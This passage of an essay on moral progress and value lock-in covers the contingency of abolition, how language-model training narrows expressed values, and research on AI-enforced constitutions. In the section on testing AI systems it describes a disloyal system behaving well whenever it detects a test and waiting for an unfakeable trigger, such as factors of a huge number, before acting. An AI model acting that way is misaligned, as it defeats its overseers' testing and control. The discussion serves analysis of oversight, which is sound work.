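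Other historians think that wider cultural change made abolition likely. David Eltis argues that once people believed in equal rights, consistency pushed them towards opposing slavery. Abolitionism could also have started with groups other than the Quakers. French thinkers such as Montesquieu and Condorcet condemned slavery, and Methodist preachers clashed with planters who would not let them teach enslaved people to read the Bible. Brown himself thinks that Massachusetts might have outlawed slavery without a revolution. But not all of these possible starting points were independent, since the founder of the main French abolitionist society took his inspiration from a visit to London, where he met Clarkson.

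People can also live with inconsistency for a long time, as they did during the centuries when natural-rights theory went unused against slavery. Brown doubts that wealth and education alone would have ended slavery, because the richest European states of the eighteenth century were deeply committed to it. He finds it more plausible that democracy helped, by giving power to people who were rich enough to vote but not rich enough to own slaves.

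It is hard to judge how likely abolition was, because it happened in one connected wave and there are no separate cases to compare. Brown told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were very unlikely, but in *Making Sense of Moral Change* he says only that today's worldwide consensus against slavery was not inevitable. He sees the start of the movement as the least likely step. Once the movement existed, it lobbied for some fifty years and could wait for a friendly Parliament. The evidence therefore supports the view that abolition could easily have come several decades later, but it is much less informative about whether slavery could have survived for another thousand years.

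But even a delay of a few decades could become permanent if value lock-in came first.

### Does past moral progress predict more of it?

Attitudes to slavery, democracy and the treatment of women have improved over the past few centuries, by the standards most people now hold. If a reliable cause such as better education produced these changes, it might also lead future people to the moral insights we still lack. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill call this at best a weak argument for expecting most people with power to end up with the correct moral view.

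They point out that we judge past change by the values it produced, so we naturally think history moved in the right direction if it moved towards what we now believe. We may then overlook losses that other moral views would count. A classical utilitarian, for example, could regret that families became smaller. If American women had kept having at least four children each, more than a billion people might now live in the United States.

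This objection is weaker for slavery than for family size. We don't need modern values to know that slavery was bad for enslaved people, since they fought and fled to escape it. But few moral questions have such clear evidence from the people affected, and even this evidence did not settle the matter for those who profited from slavery.

Whatever caused past progress may also stop. Perhaps liberal values spread because liberal societies did better economically in an industrial age, an advantage that could vanish if AGI does all the work. Perhaps countries adopted similar values to make trade easier and war less likely, which would not show that the values were right. Or perhaps liberal ideas happened to spread in a single wave, and a German victory in the Second World War would have started a different one. Abolition fits this last explanation fairly well, because it depended so much on one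 country's power.

Finally, some victims can't campaign for themselves, such as chickens and digital minds designed never to complain. People who do not yet exist can't campaign to be born, either. Humans kill about 200 million chickens a day, and factory farming did not exist in 1900, so by this measure the world has become worse during a period of supposed progress.

The Quakers are some evidence that people can start a movement on behalf of others, since the Germantown signers were not enslaved themselves. But they could see slavery around them, and they knew that enslaved people hated it. Brown also doubts that recognising a wrong is enough to make people act. He told 80,000 Hours that he considers the amount of meat he eats ethically indefensible but eats it anyway.

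## Language models today: what training and use do to minority values

The Quakers spread their case against slavery through meetings, pamphlets and letters between people who trusted each other. People now take many moral questions to large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and write answers to users' requests. Wiblin (2026) writes in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* that hundreds of millions of people already ask AI about politics, personal problems and how to treat others. If these systems seldom express minority views, fewer people may come across an important insight while they can still act on it.

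### How a model could narrow the range of values

A language model first learns to predict text, so it trains most on views that many people have written down. People who lack internet access or write in less common languages contribute little of that text. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that English dominated the training data of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, although English had 1.3 billion speakers, compared with 1.1 billion for Mandarin and 600 million for Hindi.

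In the next stage, preference training, people compare pairs of answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. A penalty stops the model from moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, argue that the usual form of this penalty gives majority opinions too much weight.

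For example, suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and before this training the model gives each equally often. The standard method scores A higher by the logarithm of 4, because four raters chose A for every one who chose B. After full training, the odds of A over B are 4^(1/β) to 1, where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, the model still gives B a fifth of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer it. If β is 0.1, a common setting, it gives B about once in a million answers. A weak penalty lets training change the model more, but it also makes the model give the majority's answer almost every time. Slocum and colleagues propose a method that lets developers control the variety of answers separately.

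The effect of preference training also depends on who the raters are and how developers combine their judgements. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite Santurkar and colleagues (2023), who found that preference training moved models towards the opinions of liberal, richer and better-educated people and away from those of older and religious people. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) compares ways of handling disagreement between raters. Keeping every rating reduced the model's toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for a majority vote and only 0.039 for full consensus. This shows that dissenting raters had useful information, although the experiment measured toxic language and did not test whether the model could express minority views.

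Preference training does not always have a large effect on the range of values a model expresses, but it seldom seems to widen that range. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found that several small open models gave almost as varied arguments about values after such training as before. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) tested two training methods with ratings from humans and from an AI system. In most cases, training worsened the balance between different countries' values or failed to improve it.

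Once the company releases the model, millions of people get similar answers from it. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) suggests that this gives people around the world a shared set of ideas, and that they may adopt a model's framing of a question without noticing. The effect could be stronger in close-knit groups of similar people. A simulation in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) gives tentative evidence that a model has more influence when people hear less varied views from each other, although the paper calls this speculative.

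Text that a model writes, and text that people write after using it, can become training data for the next model. A view that the first model rarely expressed may then be even rarer in the text the next one learns from.

### Do current models express minority views?

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose a favourite from four answers to each. Some of the answers expressed opposite values. For example, one answer might comfort a grieving person by appealing to their faith, and another by saying that healing takes time. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models and used another model to judge which values their answers expressed.

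People's preferences varied widely in every country. Almost all of the models' English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model answered the same request four times, at least one answer expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases on average. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi. The judging model's labels matched the researchers' labels 80–91% of the time, so its mistakes probably don't explain the gap.

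Many people hold traditional values. If models neglect even these, they probably neglect much rarer values too, but the survey did not test this. Similarly, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) finds that models favour secular framings of moral questions. It suggests that developers train models to be broadly acceptable, which discourages the models from making religious claims.

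*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared 51,776 human verdicts with verdicts from ten models on 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. It also sorted the reasons people and models gave into 60 values. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions of values, but only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

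Models and people mostly agreed on dilemmas where nearly everyone gave the same verdict. Where people were evenly split, the share of "acceptable" verdicts differed between models and people by at least 30 percentage points. Some of this gap is expected, because each model was compared with a crowd, and one person asked the same question thirty times would also repeat their answer. But a panel of different models matched people's verdicts only slightly better than the best single models did, so their verdicts also seem to reflect a similarly narrow range of views. The models tested included OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which are no longer current, and newer models may differ.

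Researchers also disagree about what a model should aim for. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the goals of matching the distribution of public opinion, giving every view equal visibility, and improving access for minorities. A model that matched public opinion perfectly would express a view held by one person in a thousand in about one answer in a thousand. Such a model would do little for rare insights, because helping them requires presenting some views far more often than their popularity warrants.

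### What models can do when someone asks

Models express a much wider range of values when users ask for variety. Zhang and colleagues asked a model for four answers that "represent diverse values", without naming any. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one answer that put economic or physical security first rose from 30% to 53%. They conclude that models have learned about these values but don't express them by default. Preference training also worked better with these more varied answers, since raters can only choose among the views they are shown. Answers from one model prompted this way were more useful than ordinary answers from all 21 models.

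Russo and colleagues had some success with a similar method. They prompted models with values that people often mention in dilemmas of the same kind, which brought the models' verdicts 64.3% closer to people's. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that found newer models' factual claims to be more varied than older models', though less varied than those in web search results.

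Models can also be persuasive. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, given basic facts about the person it was debating, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. In another, short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. These experiments did not test unpopular moral views, but they suggest that a model could help a minority with a good argument persuade others.

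People who already hold a rare view benefit most from a model's ability to state it well and answer objections, because people who have never heard of the view don't know to ask about it. A model's default answers may therefore matter more for the spread of an important insight than the answers it can give when asked.

### Can people and models trap each other in a false belief?

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people and models keep learning from each other. They use "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes irreversibly entrenched in a population. Unlike value lock-in, this can happen without powerful actors.

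Their mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 people, all estimating the same unknown number. At each step, every person makes a noisy measurement and also learns the AI's estimate. The AI bases its estimate on what the people believe, but people treat that estimate as independent evidence, so they count their own beliefs twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it on again.

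Let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI, where 1 means trusting the other's stated confidence as fully as one's own. Each trip around the loop multiplies confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is 1 or less, everyone eventually converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while new evidence comes in at a constant rate. Early errors then outweigh later measurements, and the chance of converging on the truth is zero. With 100 people, this happens if both kinds of trust are just above 0.1.

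Having millions of users may not be enough to meet this condition because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people may give each source less weight as the group grows. The mathematical model also leaves out conversations between people, and its AI learns only from people's beliefs. The model suits factual questions better than moral ones because it assumes that everyone can measure the true answer equally well. Rare insights usually involve a few people noticing something that others have missed, and the model contains no such group.

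Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 AI agents, all based on the small OpenAI model GPT-4.1-Nano. Each agent started with an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The agents then consulted an "authority" that they believed to be an expert, although its only information was the agents' own beliefs. On all four topics, opinions gathered near one end of the scale, and some agents completely reversed their views. On one topic, the average moved from about the middle of the scale to 0.9 out of 1. The researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. The simulations therefore show that opinions can converge at that level of trust, but they don't show that real people trust chatbots that much.

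### What real conversations show

To look for the same effect in real life, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They arranged the concepts from these conversations in a tree, with general categories at the top and specific ideas at the bottom. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. To measure diversity, they picked random pairs of concepts from users' messages and measured the size of the smallest category containing both. The score is 0 if all the concepts are identical and 1 if they are all unrelated.

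On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three of the site's switches to a new model version for which there were enough data. Some other measures gave a less clear result for one of these switches. Over the whole period, diversity fell among GPT-4 conversations and rose among GPT-3.5 conversations.

A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for time, language and other factors. Each new version was associated with a small drop in the main measure, about an eighth of the regression's residual standard deviation, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The other five measures also fell, two of them significantly.

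The data can't show that feedback between people and models caused these drops. Slow trends are unlikely to explain a sudden drop on the day the chatbot switched versions, but a new version might have changed which tasks people used it for without changing their values. The messages also show only what people chose to type. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. They suggest a randomised experiment, for example with a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for some users.

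### A mathematical model of a society with AI assistants

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a mathematical model of a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Their results include no data on real users.

In the model, each assistant keeps a running average of its user's past values. A person's values change through random exploration, the influence of acquaintances and the assistant, and experience. The assistant pulls its user back towards the running average, and experience pulls people towards the values that would best serve their own group in its current circumstances.

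The average is always out of date, so people's values adapt more slowly to changing conditions when they use the assistants. If conditions change at a steady rate, a user's values lag behind by (α + λ)/(λw) steps, where α is the assistant's influence, λ is how quickly it updates its picture of the user, and w is how quickly the user learns from experience. With the default values (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 when the assistant has no influence. Assistants that update faster cause less delay.

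The convergence theorem covers groups that would be best served by different values. If conditions stay the same, each assistant's values eventually match its user's, and the assistant stops shifting them. Where people's values settle then depends on how strongly people influence each other compared with how much they learn from experience. When social influence is overwhelming, everyone ends up with the average of all the groups' ideal values.

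This average can be bad for every group, but small groups usually lose the most. Suppose the ideal position is +1 for 10% of people and −1 for everyone else. Everyone gets the average, −0.8, which is 0.2 from the majority's ideal but 1.8 from the minority's.

AI plays no part in this final outcome, so the theorem is not evidence that assistants make people's values more alike. The outcome also changes if people ignore anyone whose values are too different from their own. Separate groups can then keep their values indefinitely. A rare value system could survive this way, but its holders would have no influence on anyone outside their group.

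In another version of the model, assistants learn partly from their users and partly from a fixed set of values that the developer chose. The developer's values pull on everyone, including people who have no contact with each other. For example, two groups might have ideals at +1 and −1, with the developer's values at 0. If the developer's pull is as strong as learning from experience and there is no social influence, each group ends up halfway between its own ideal and the developer's values. If social influence is as strong as the other two, each group keeps only a quarter of its original distance from the centre. A developer could spread an important insight this way, or draw people away from one that it lacked.

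Assistants that learn from each other's output can also converge, even if their users never meet. In a simulation of two such users, the assistants became more like each other and no longer closely matched their own users.

The model's biggest weakness for moral questions is that it counts values as good if they suit the surrounding society. By that standard, a Quaker who opposed slavery in seventeenth-century Barbados would count as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones, and that loyalty to past values might protect human rights when a society turns against them. The model also leaves out births and deaths, so it is of little use for studying periods longer than a generation.

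### The values that developers write down

Developers choose some of their models' values, and some developers publish them. OpenAI introduced its Model Spec in 2024, and Anthropic published the current constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. Tomašev and colleagues describe such documents as a mixture of broad aims, prohibitions, rules and ways of resolving conflicts. The documents also describe character traits, such as honesty and curiosity. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. These documents guide a model's behaviour and are much weaker than a constitution that AI systems enforce on a whole society.

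For people with unusual values, written principles have an advantage over preference training because outsiders can read them and argue for changes. It is hard to argue with the combined effect of thousands of ratings. But the company may not listen, and outsiders still need to check that the model follows the principles.

Anthropic's constitution says that rules are predictable and easier to check, but "can lead to poor outcomes when followed rigidly", while judgement can adapt to new situations. Tomašev and colleagues think an approach that favours judgement should cope better with change. It may also be better for rare insights, because a model with good judgement could take seriously an argument its developers had never considered. But users find it harder to predict which values such a model will apply to a disputed question.

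A company could also let the public help write the principles. Tomašev and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2024), who trained a model on principles from a public consultation. The model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard tests. Consulting the public makes the process less dependent on a few employees, but a very rare view might still have little influence, since few of the people consulted would hold it. A constitution could also have different principles for different contexts, so that a user could ask the model to reason from a particular moral perspective.

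### Could the character of today's models have lasting effects?

MacAskill argues that AI character, meaning the personality and dispositions that developers give their models, is one of the most important and neglected influences on the long-run future. In his interview with Wiblin, he says that AI systems will advise heads of state, do important research, and make more and more decisions for people who trust them. A handful of people in a few companies now decide what these systems will be like.

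Some effects would come from everyday conversations, and others from rare events such as a constitutional crisis or an attempt to seize power. MacAskill also thinks today's choices will set precedents for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He would prefer models to help people reflect on their own values and consider how their actions affect others, without promoting a particular moral view.

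If powerful people use such models, the models could give rare insights a better chance than models that only carry out instructions would. But that depends on how well the developers understand good reflection. Wiblin points out that many people would find it disturbing if an AI system tried to improve them, especially if its developers had a very different philosophy from their own.

An obvious objection is that companies replace their models, and rewrite the documents that guide them, too often for any one model's values to last. Anthropic researchers described constitutional AI in 2022, and the company published a new constitution less than four years later. A mistake in one model could disappear with the next, or users could switch to a competitor's model. On this view, the character of today's models is unlikely to cause persistent path-dependence.

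The objection is weaker if each model helps to shape its successor. Developers may keep the same training methods and principles, and users may pass on values through their ratings and writing. Qiu and colleagues saw diversity fall at the points when new versions replaced old ones. If each replacement gave people a fresh start, one would expect diversity to rise. But their evidence is too uncertain to show that values usually carry over between models.

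A short-lived model could also have lasting effects by influencing a decision that is hard to reverse. MacAskill expects AI character to have most of its impact in the near term, by affecting problems such as the concentration of power. If a model advising a government during a crisis helps one faction take permanent control, replacing the model a few months later will not undo the result.

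## A constitution enforced by AI: how values could be kept unchanged

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would make it technically possible for AI systems to keep one set of values in force without anyone being able to replace those systems. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution to do this and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its values for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. By contrast, a company can replace a language model within months, and users who dislike its values can switch to another.

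MacAskill, writing for Forethought, describes a simple way that a dominant power, such as a country, company or alliance, could make its constitution apply forever. It would train an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. It would then put this AGI in charge of the country, or build all police and military robots to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. It would also store copies of the AGI in several places and occasionally reload the original to check that the systems in charge still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares reloading the original to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

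AI at roughly human level would suffice for all of this, although it might take time after the first AGI to develop systems that are stable enough.

### Storing values as a mind

A written constitution gives little guidance on cases its writers never imagined, so Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a mind that can answer questions about them. If whole-brain emulation (a working software copy of a particular person's brain) becomes possible, the founders could store emulations of themselves. Otherwise, they could discuss hundreds of difficult cases with a newly designed AGI and leave it enough information about themselves to predict what they would have said about other cases.

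The founders could store almost any values this way, such as a requirement that all decisions be democratic, a permanent ban on weapons of mass destruction, or reverence for one religion. The exceptions are values that oppose lock-in itself, and decision procedures that can't stay stable for long.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that nobody can write a complete specification of human values, because people rely on most of their values without noticing them. King Midas, for example, wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot that he also wanted to eat. This is a strong objection to writing values down as a formula, but a much weaker one to storing a mind, because a mind includes implicit values. Heylighen also thinks language models absorb human values from text without anyone listing them. Still, founders who trained a new AGI could not easily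 check that it had learned the values they never thought to mention.

### Copying the mind without errors

Computer memory occasionally fails, for example when a cosmic ray flips a bit from 0 to 1. Error correction fixes this by storing extra copies of the data and restoring the value that most of them have. The chance that random damage changes the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies.

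A reader asked Finnveden how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) for a billion years with less than a 1% chance of error. In his example, he assumed that each bit has about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of failing on any given day, a typical rate for ordinary memory. The computer stores every bit five times and resets all five copies to the majority value once a day, so an error lasts only if at least three copies fail on the same day. Over a billion years, the chance that this happens to even one bit in the petabyte is about 1 in 10,000.

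Error correction inside one computer can't save the data if an earthquake destroys the building, so Finnveden's scheme also keeps copies at five separate sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance of failing on any day, and engineers replace a failed site within a day, there is a 99.96% chance that the five sites never all fail at once during the billion years. The scheme takes 25 times the original storage, which would be a lot for all of a civilisation's data but little for the minds of a few judges. It assumes that someone is still supplying electricity and replacing worn-out hardware.

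Calculations, like data, need protection from errors. A computer can run each step on several pieces of hardware and pass on the most common result. The hardware needed to keep the error rate constant grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even an enormous calculation remains practical.

### Giving AI systems the task

Past rulers depended on soldiers and officials who had aims of their own, and many fell when those people joined a coup or declined to stop one. An institution whose AI systems did all the essential work, from commanding the army to producing energy, would not have this weakness, and its human population could not bring it down by going on strike.

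This depends on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues count a system as aligned with the institution if it is competent and only ever harms the institution by accident. Nobody yet knows how to build an AGI that reliably meets this standard, and the paper cites several arguments that this could be very difficult.

The paper argues that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the alignment problem. Human-level systems are enough, so nobody has to align a superintelligence. A dominant institution could also ban unaligned AI. Without that competition, it could use slow, expensive systems and spend years studying how they think. Finally, the founders might accept an AGI that shared most of their values, because the alternative is to hand power to many human generations, each a little different from the last.

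This answer is reasonable for an institution that is already dominant and has plenty of time, but less convincing for the period before that, when rivals may be rushing to deploy systems they have barely tested. Finnveden and colleagues don't claim that anyone will solve alignment in time. They think that if nobody does, the likely result is rule by misaligned AI systems rather than a return to ordinary human politics. People with rare values would therefore have little reason to hope that this step fails.

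### Asking the original to judge new cases

An AI system that has been stored perfectly may still change once it starts working. It has to learn about the world to act competently, and learning may shift its goals if they are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as they seem to be in humans. The concepts that define a goal can also change. For instance, a system told to preserve democracy would have to decide who counts as a voter once people can copy digital minds.

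*AGI and Lock-in* calls such changes value drift, and its main remedy is to keep an unused copy of the original mind. When a new kind of case arises, the institution starts this copy, tells it only what it needs to know, and asks for a judgement. The systems that do the everyday work learn more, which gives them more chances to drift, so fresher copies supervise them. For example, an AI doing research might think about a problem for months, while a copy that has spent much less time on it approves or rejects each design.

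The hard part is telling drift from a sensible response to new facts. The paper suggests three signs:

- The system now wants something that plainly contradicts the original values.
- A less-informed copy, after hearing a fair summary of what the system wants, is confident that it has broken a rule the original would never have wanted broken.
- Copies reach different conclusions when they hear the same arguments in a different order.

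The second sign can be misleading, since a good decision can sound terrible in a summary that leaves out a crucial fact. A less-informed copy would therefore need very strong reasons to overrule a better-informed one.

The institution could also test its systems in simulated crises. A disloyal system might behave well whenever it detected signs of a test, but testers who were at least as capable could spot the same clues and remove them. But some situations are easy to recognise and almost impossible to fake. For example, a disloyal system could wait to act until it saw the factors of a huge number that nobody can yet factor, and no test could include those factors. Supervisors would therefore have to watch closely whenever something unprecedented happened, or read the system's intentions from its internal computations. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a patient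 institution could eventually build AGI transparent enough for this, but they are quite uncertain.

This resetting and testing could seriously wrong the AI systems if they have moral status. The paper sets the problem aside, partly because unscrupulous rulers might go ahead anyway.

### Majority votes and shared mistakes

The institution can also put important decisions to a vote. Suppose that five copies of the original mind judge a case, and each has a 1% chance of drifting while it thinks. A majority drifts only if at least three copies do. If they drift independently, the probability is

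10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001,

or about once in 100,000 cases. Eleven copies would reduce it to about once in two billion.

But the copies have the same mind, so an argument that misleads one of them may well mislead them all. Suppose each copy still drifts in 1% of cases, but a tenth of that risk comes from causes that affect every copy at once. Then all the copies drift together in 0.1% of cases, and adding more voters can't reduce that.

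| Number of copies | Majority drifts if all causes are independent | Majority drifts if a tenth of the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 11 | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

An institution that faced one such case a year would, on average, have a shared failure within about a thousand years, a very short time compared with a million.

Finnveden and colleagues recommend having AI copies vote to correct drift only when it is effectively random. For drift with a cause that the copies share, they would give each copy a different summary of the evidence and let the copies discuss their conclusions. This would expose an argument that persuades the copies only if they hear it first, but not one that persuades them in any order. A less-informed copy might still object, but it couldn't tell whether the others had made a mistake or discovered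 something important.

### Reflection or stability

An institution that feared such arguments could design weak AI systems to recognise a troublesome line of thought and keep it from other systems. When it had to make a decision without that line of thought, it could choose a safe but not ideal option. It could also stop all philosophy and, in an extreme case, all technological progress to prevent new dilemmas. Finnveden and colleagues point out that even an incoherent set of values could last if nobody were allowed to examine it.

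It may be hard to stop philosophy while letting technology advance, because new technology raises moral questions. For example, an institution devoted to happiness would have to judge whether a proposed new kind of mind was really happy. If its reasoning were flawed, it could fill the galaxy with minds that weren't happy while believing that its values had never changed. An institution that avoided all such questions might have to give up most of what it could have achieved. These risks and losses don't make lock-in infeasible, but they do make it less attractive to founders who care how the future turns out.

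If moral realism is true, or if careful thinkers tend to reach the same conclusions for some other reason, open-minded institutions might end up with similar values even if they started with different ones. Finnveden and colleagues accept that their claim would then apply only to institutions that refused to investigate certain questions, and they hope such institutions would be rare.

### Disasters and human rivals

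Natural disasters are a fairly small threat to an institution with copies all over the world. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Toby Ord's estimate of about a 1 in 10,000 chance that natural disasters will cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse this century. Pandemics would not affect AI systems. The main danger from asteroids and huge volcanic eruptions is dust that blocks sunlight for years and kills crops, but AI systems don't need food and could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled.

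The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years, so an institution meant to last longer would have to move. It could settle a few nearby star systems and stay in contact, with delays of a few years. If it spread further, each branch could carry the same stored values and a procedure, agreed in advance, for settling any differences when branches met.

People are a more obvious threat. The paper assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power, so the question is whether anyone could take that power away. In the extreme case, the institution could assign an AI system to watch each person constantly. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's. At that price, watching one person would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching everyone would cost several times what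 the world economy produces. But the price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the cost per person would be about $2,400 a year after twenty years, and AGI might make the world far richer in the meantime.

Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would have to stop people from building weapons that could threaten it and from leaving for parts of space it did not control. It might also have to suppress ideas, but only those that could corrupt its AI systems or help someone build a dangerous technology. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a single attack might do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one.

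### Rulers who never die and successors who never disagree

MacAskill describes three other ways to keep values fixed, which could also work in combination with constitutions enforced by AI.

The first way values could be kept unchanged is immortality. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine might also end ageing in biological rulers. It is unclear how much difference immortality would make on its own. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited in *AGI and Lock-in*, found that the average dictator would have ruled only about four years longer without ageing. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways, so immortality would matter most to rulers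 who had already protected themselves against coups and invasions.

Rulers could also design their successors. Most new minds after AGI will probably be artificial, and their makers will be able to choose what those minds want. A dictator could create a population that sincerely supported him, so he would not need secret police. MacAskill worries that even a free society could lose a source of moral progress this way. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them, and moral progress may work similarly. If parents and developers make sure new minds share their moral views, nobody will grow up to question those views.

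People may become able to edit their own beliefs and desires. A religious believer could make himself so certain of his religion that no evidence would ever change his mind. A party member might do the same to prove his loyalty. People could come under pressure to make themselves permanently unable to sympathize with views their community finds repugnant. Some changes would be hard to undo because they include a desire to keep them, such as a desire to obey a certain teacher and to keep having that desire.

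Self-modification could be especially bad for rare insights because it can lock in values without a dictator. Millions of well-meaning people could each decide never to reconsider the moral convictions of their time, some of which would be wrong.

### How ten secure years can become a million

A government doesn't need all of this technology at the start. A short period of secure rule can give it enough time to arrange a longer one, a process MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity. Finnveden and colleagues explain that this process makes lock-in easier to begin, because the rulers can spread the work over time and learn from experience how to build more stable AI. They can also postpone the choice of values. A group might first secure its power, reflect for a few centuries, and gradually become so confident in its conclusions that it is very unlikely to change them. There might be no single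 moment when its values became fixed.

MacAskill suggests that value lock-in may already have started. The US Constitution has enabled some of its framers' values to last in recognisable form for over 250 years. If the United States develops superintelligence first and builds AI-run institutions on those values, they could remain influential for as long as civilisation lasts. This example is speculative, but it shows that a group can get a head start long before the decisive technology exists.

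Rapid change after AGI could push leaders in this direction even if they have no grand plans. AI systems think much faster than people, so a human leader might live through centuries' worth of inventions and power struggles in a few years. Just to stay safe for the rest of their lives, leaders might have to enforce international agreements centrally and check all important AI systems continuously. Once they had set this up, making it last much longer could take little extra effort.

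### Possible is not the same as likely

*AGI and Lock-in* is mainly about what would be technically feasible. Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storing information and preventing disruption solid. They are less sure that AI systems would keep pursuing the stored values, because they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve that by stagnating completely. Leaving aside aliens, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

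The paper discusses only briefly whether anyone would build such an institution. One argument is that even a small yearly chance of lock-in adds up. If a society has a 0.1% chance each year of entering a stable state that it never leaves, it has a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years and a 99% chance within five thousand. This assumes that the yearly chance doesn't shrink, but a society could permanently reduce it only by making some of its own features unchangeable, which would already be a mild form of lock-in.

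Many groups would also have a motive for lock-in. Dictators want to stay in power, libertarians might want permanent limits on interference with individuals, and almost everyone might want to prevent a war that could end civilisation. But people who disagree would have to agree on what to lock in, which Finnveden and colleagues see as a bigger obstacle than cost. They also allow that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals its founders could never change. MacAskill, however, thinks it fairly likely that some people will try to control the future once they can, since people have so often tried to entrench their power or ideology.

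### Hanson's objections

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that immortality produces neither stable values nor a world ruler. Firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, but their values often change, and software changes and decays even though it never dies. Many immortals could also keep competing with each other. Hanson thinks MacAskill's argument needs one power to take over the world. He sees only one scenario in the book that might lead there, in which a single AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, and he doubts that this will happen.

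The point about immortality is correct, but *AGI and Lock-in* doesn't rely on immortality alone. Firms change partly because they have to hire new people, and software changes because people keep rewriting it. An institution that could restart its original judges and test its staff would have tools that no firm has. It is uncertain whether those tools would work for a million years, but the history of firms provides little evidence about that.

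The point about competition is harder to answer. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky replies to an earlier version of it from Hanson's blog. He agrees that technology is less likely to end rivalry between societies than to end ageing or internal disorder, but gives some reasons why rivalry might stop. The first country to automate scientific research could turn a head start of a few months into a lead equivalent to several centuries. The major powers could divide up the galaxy and commit to leaving each other alone, or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack.

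Karnofsky also notes that endless competition could have a predictable outcome. The most productive and aggressive beings might come to fill most of the galaxy and do little except compete for resources. Competition can end a bad lock-in, but it rewards values that help their holders win, and an insight about how to treat the weak may not help them do so.

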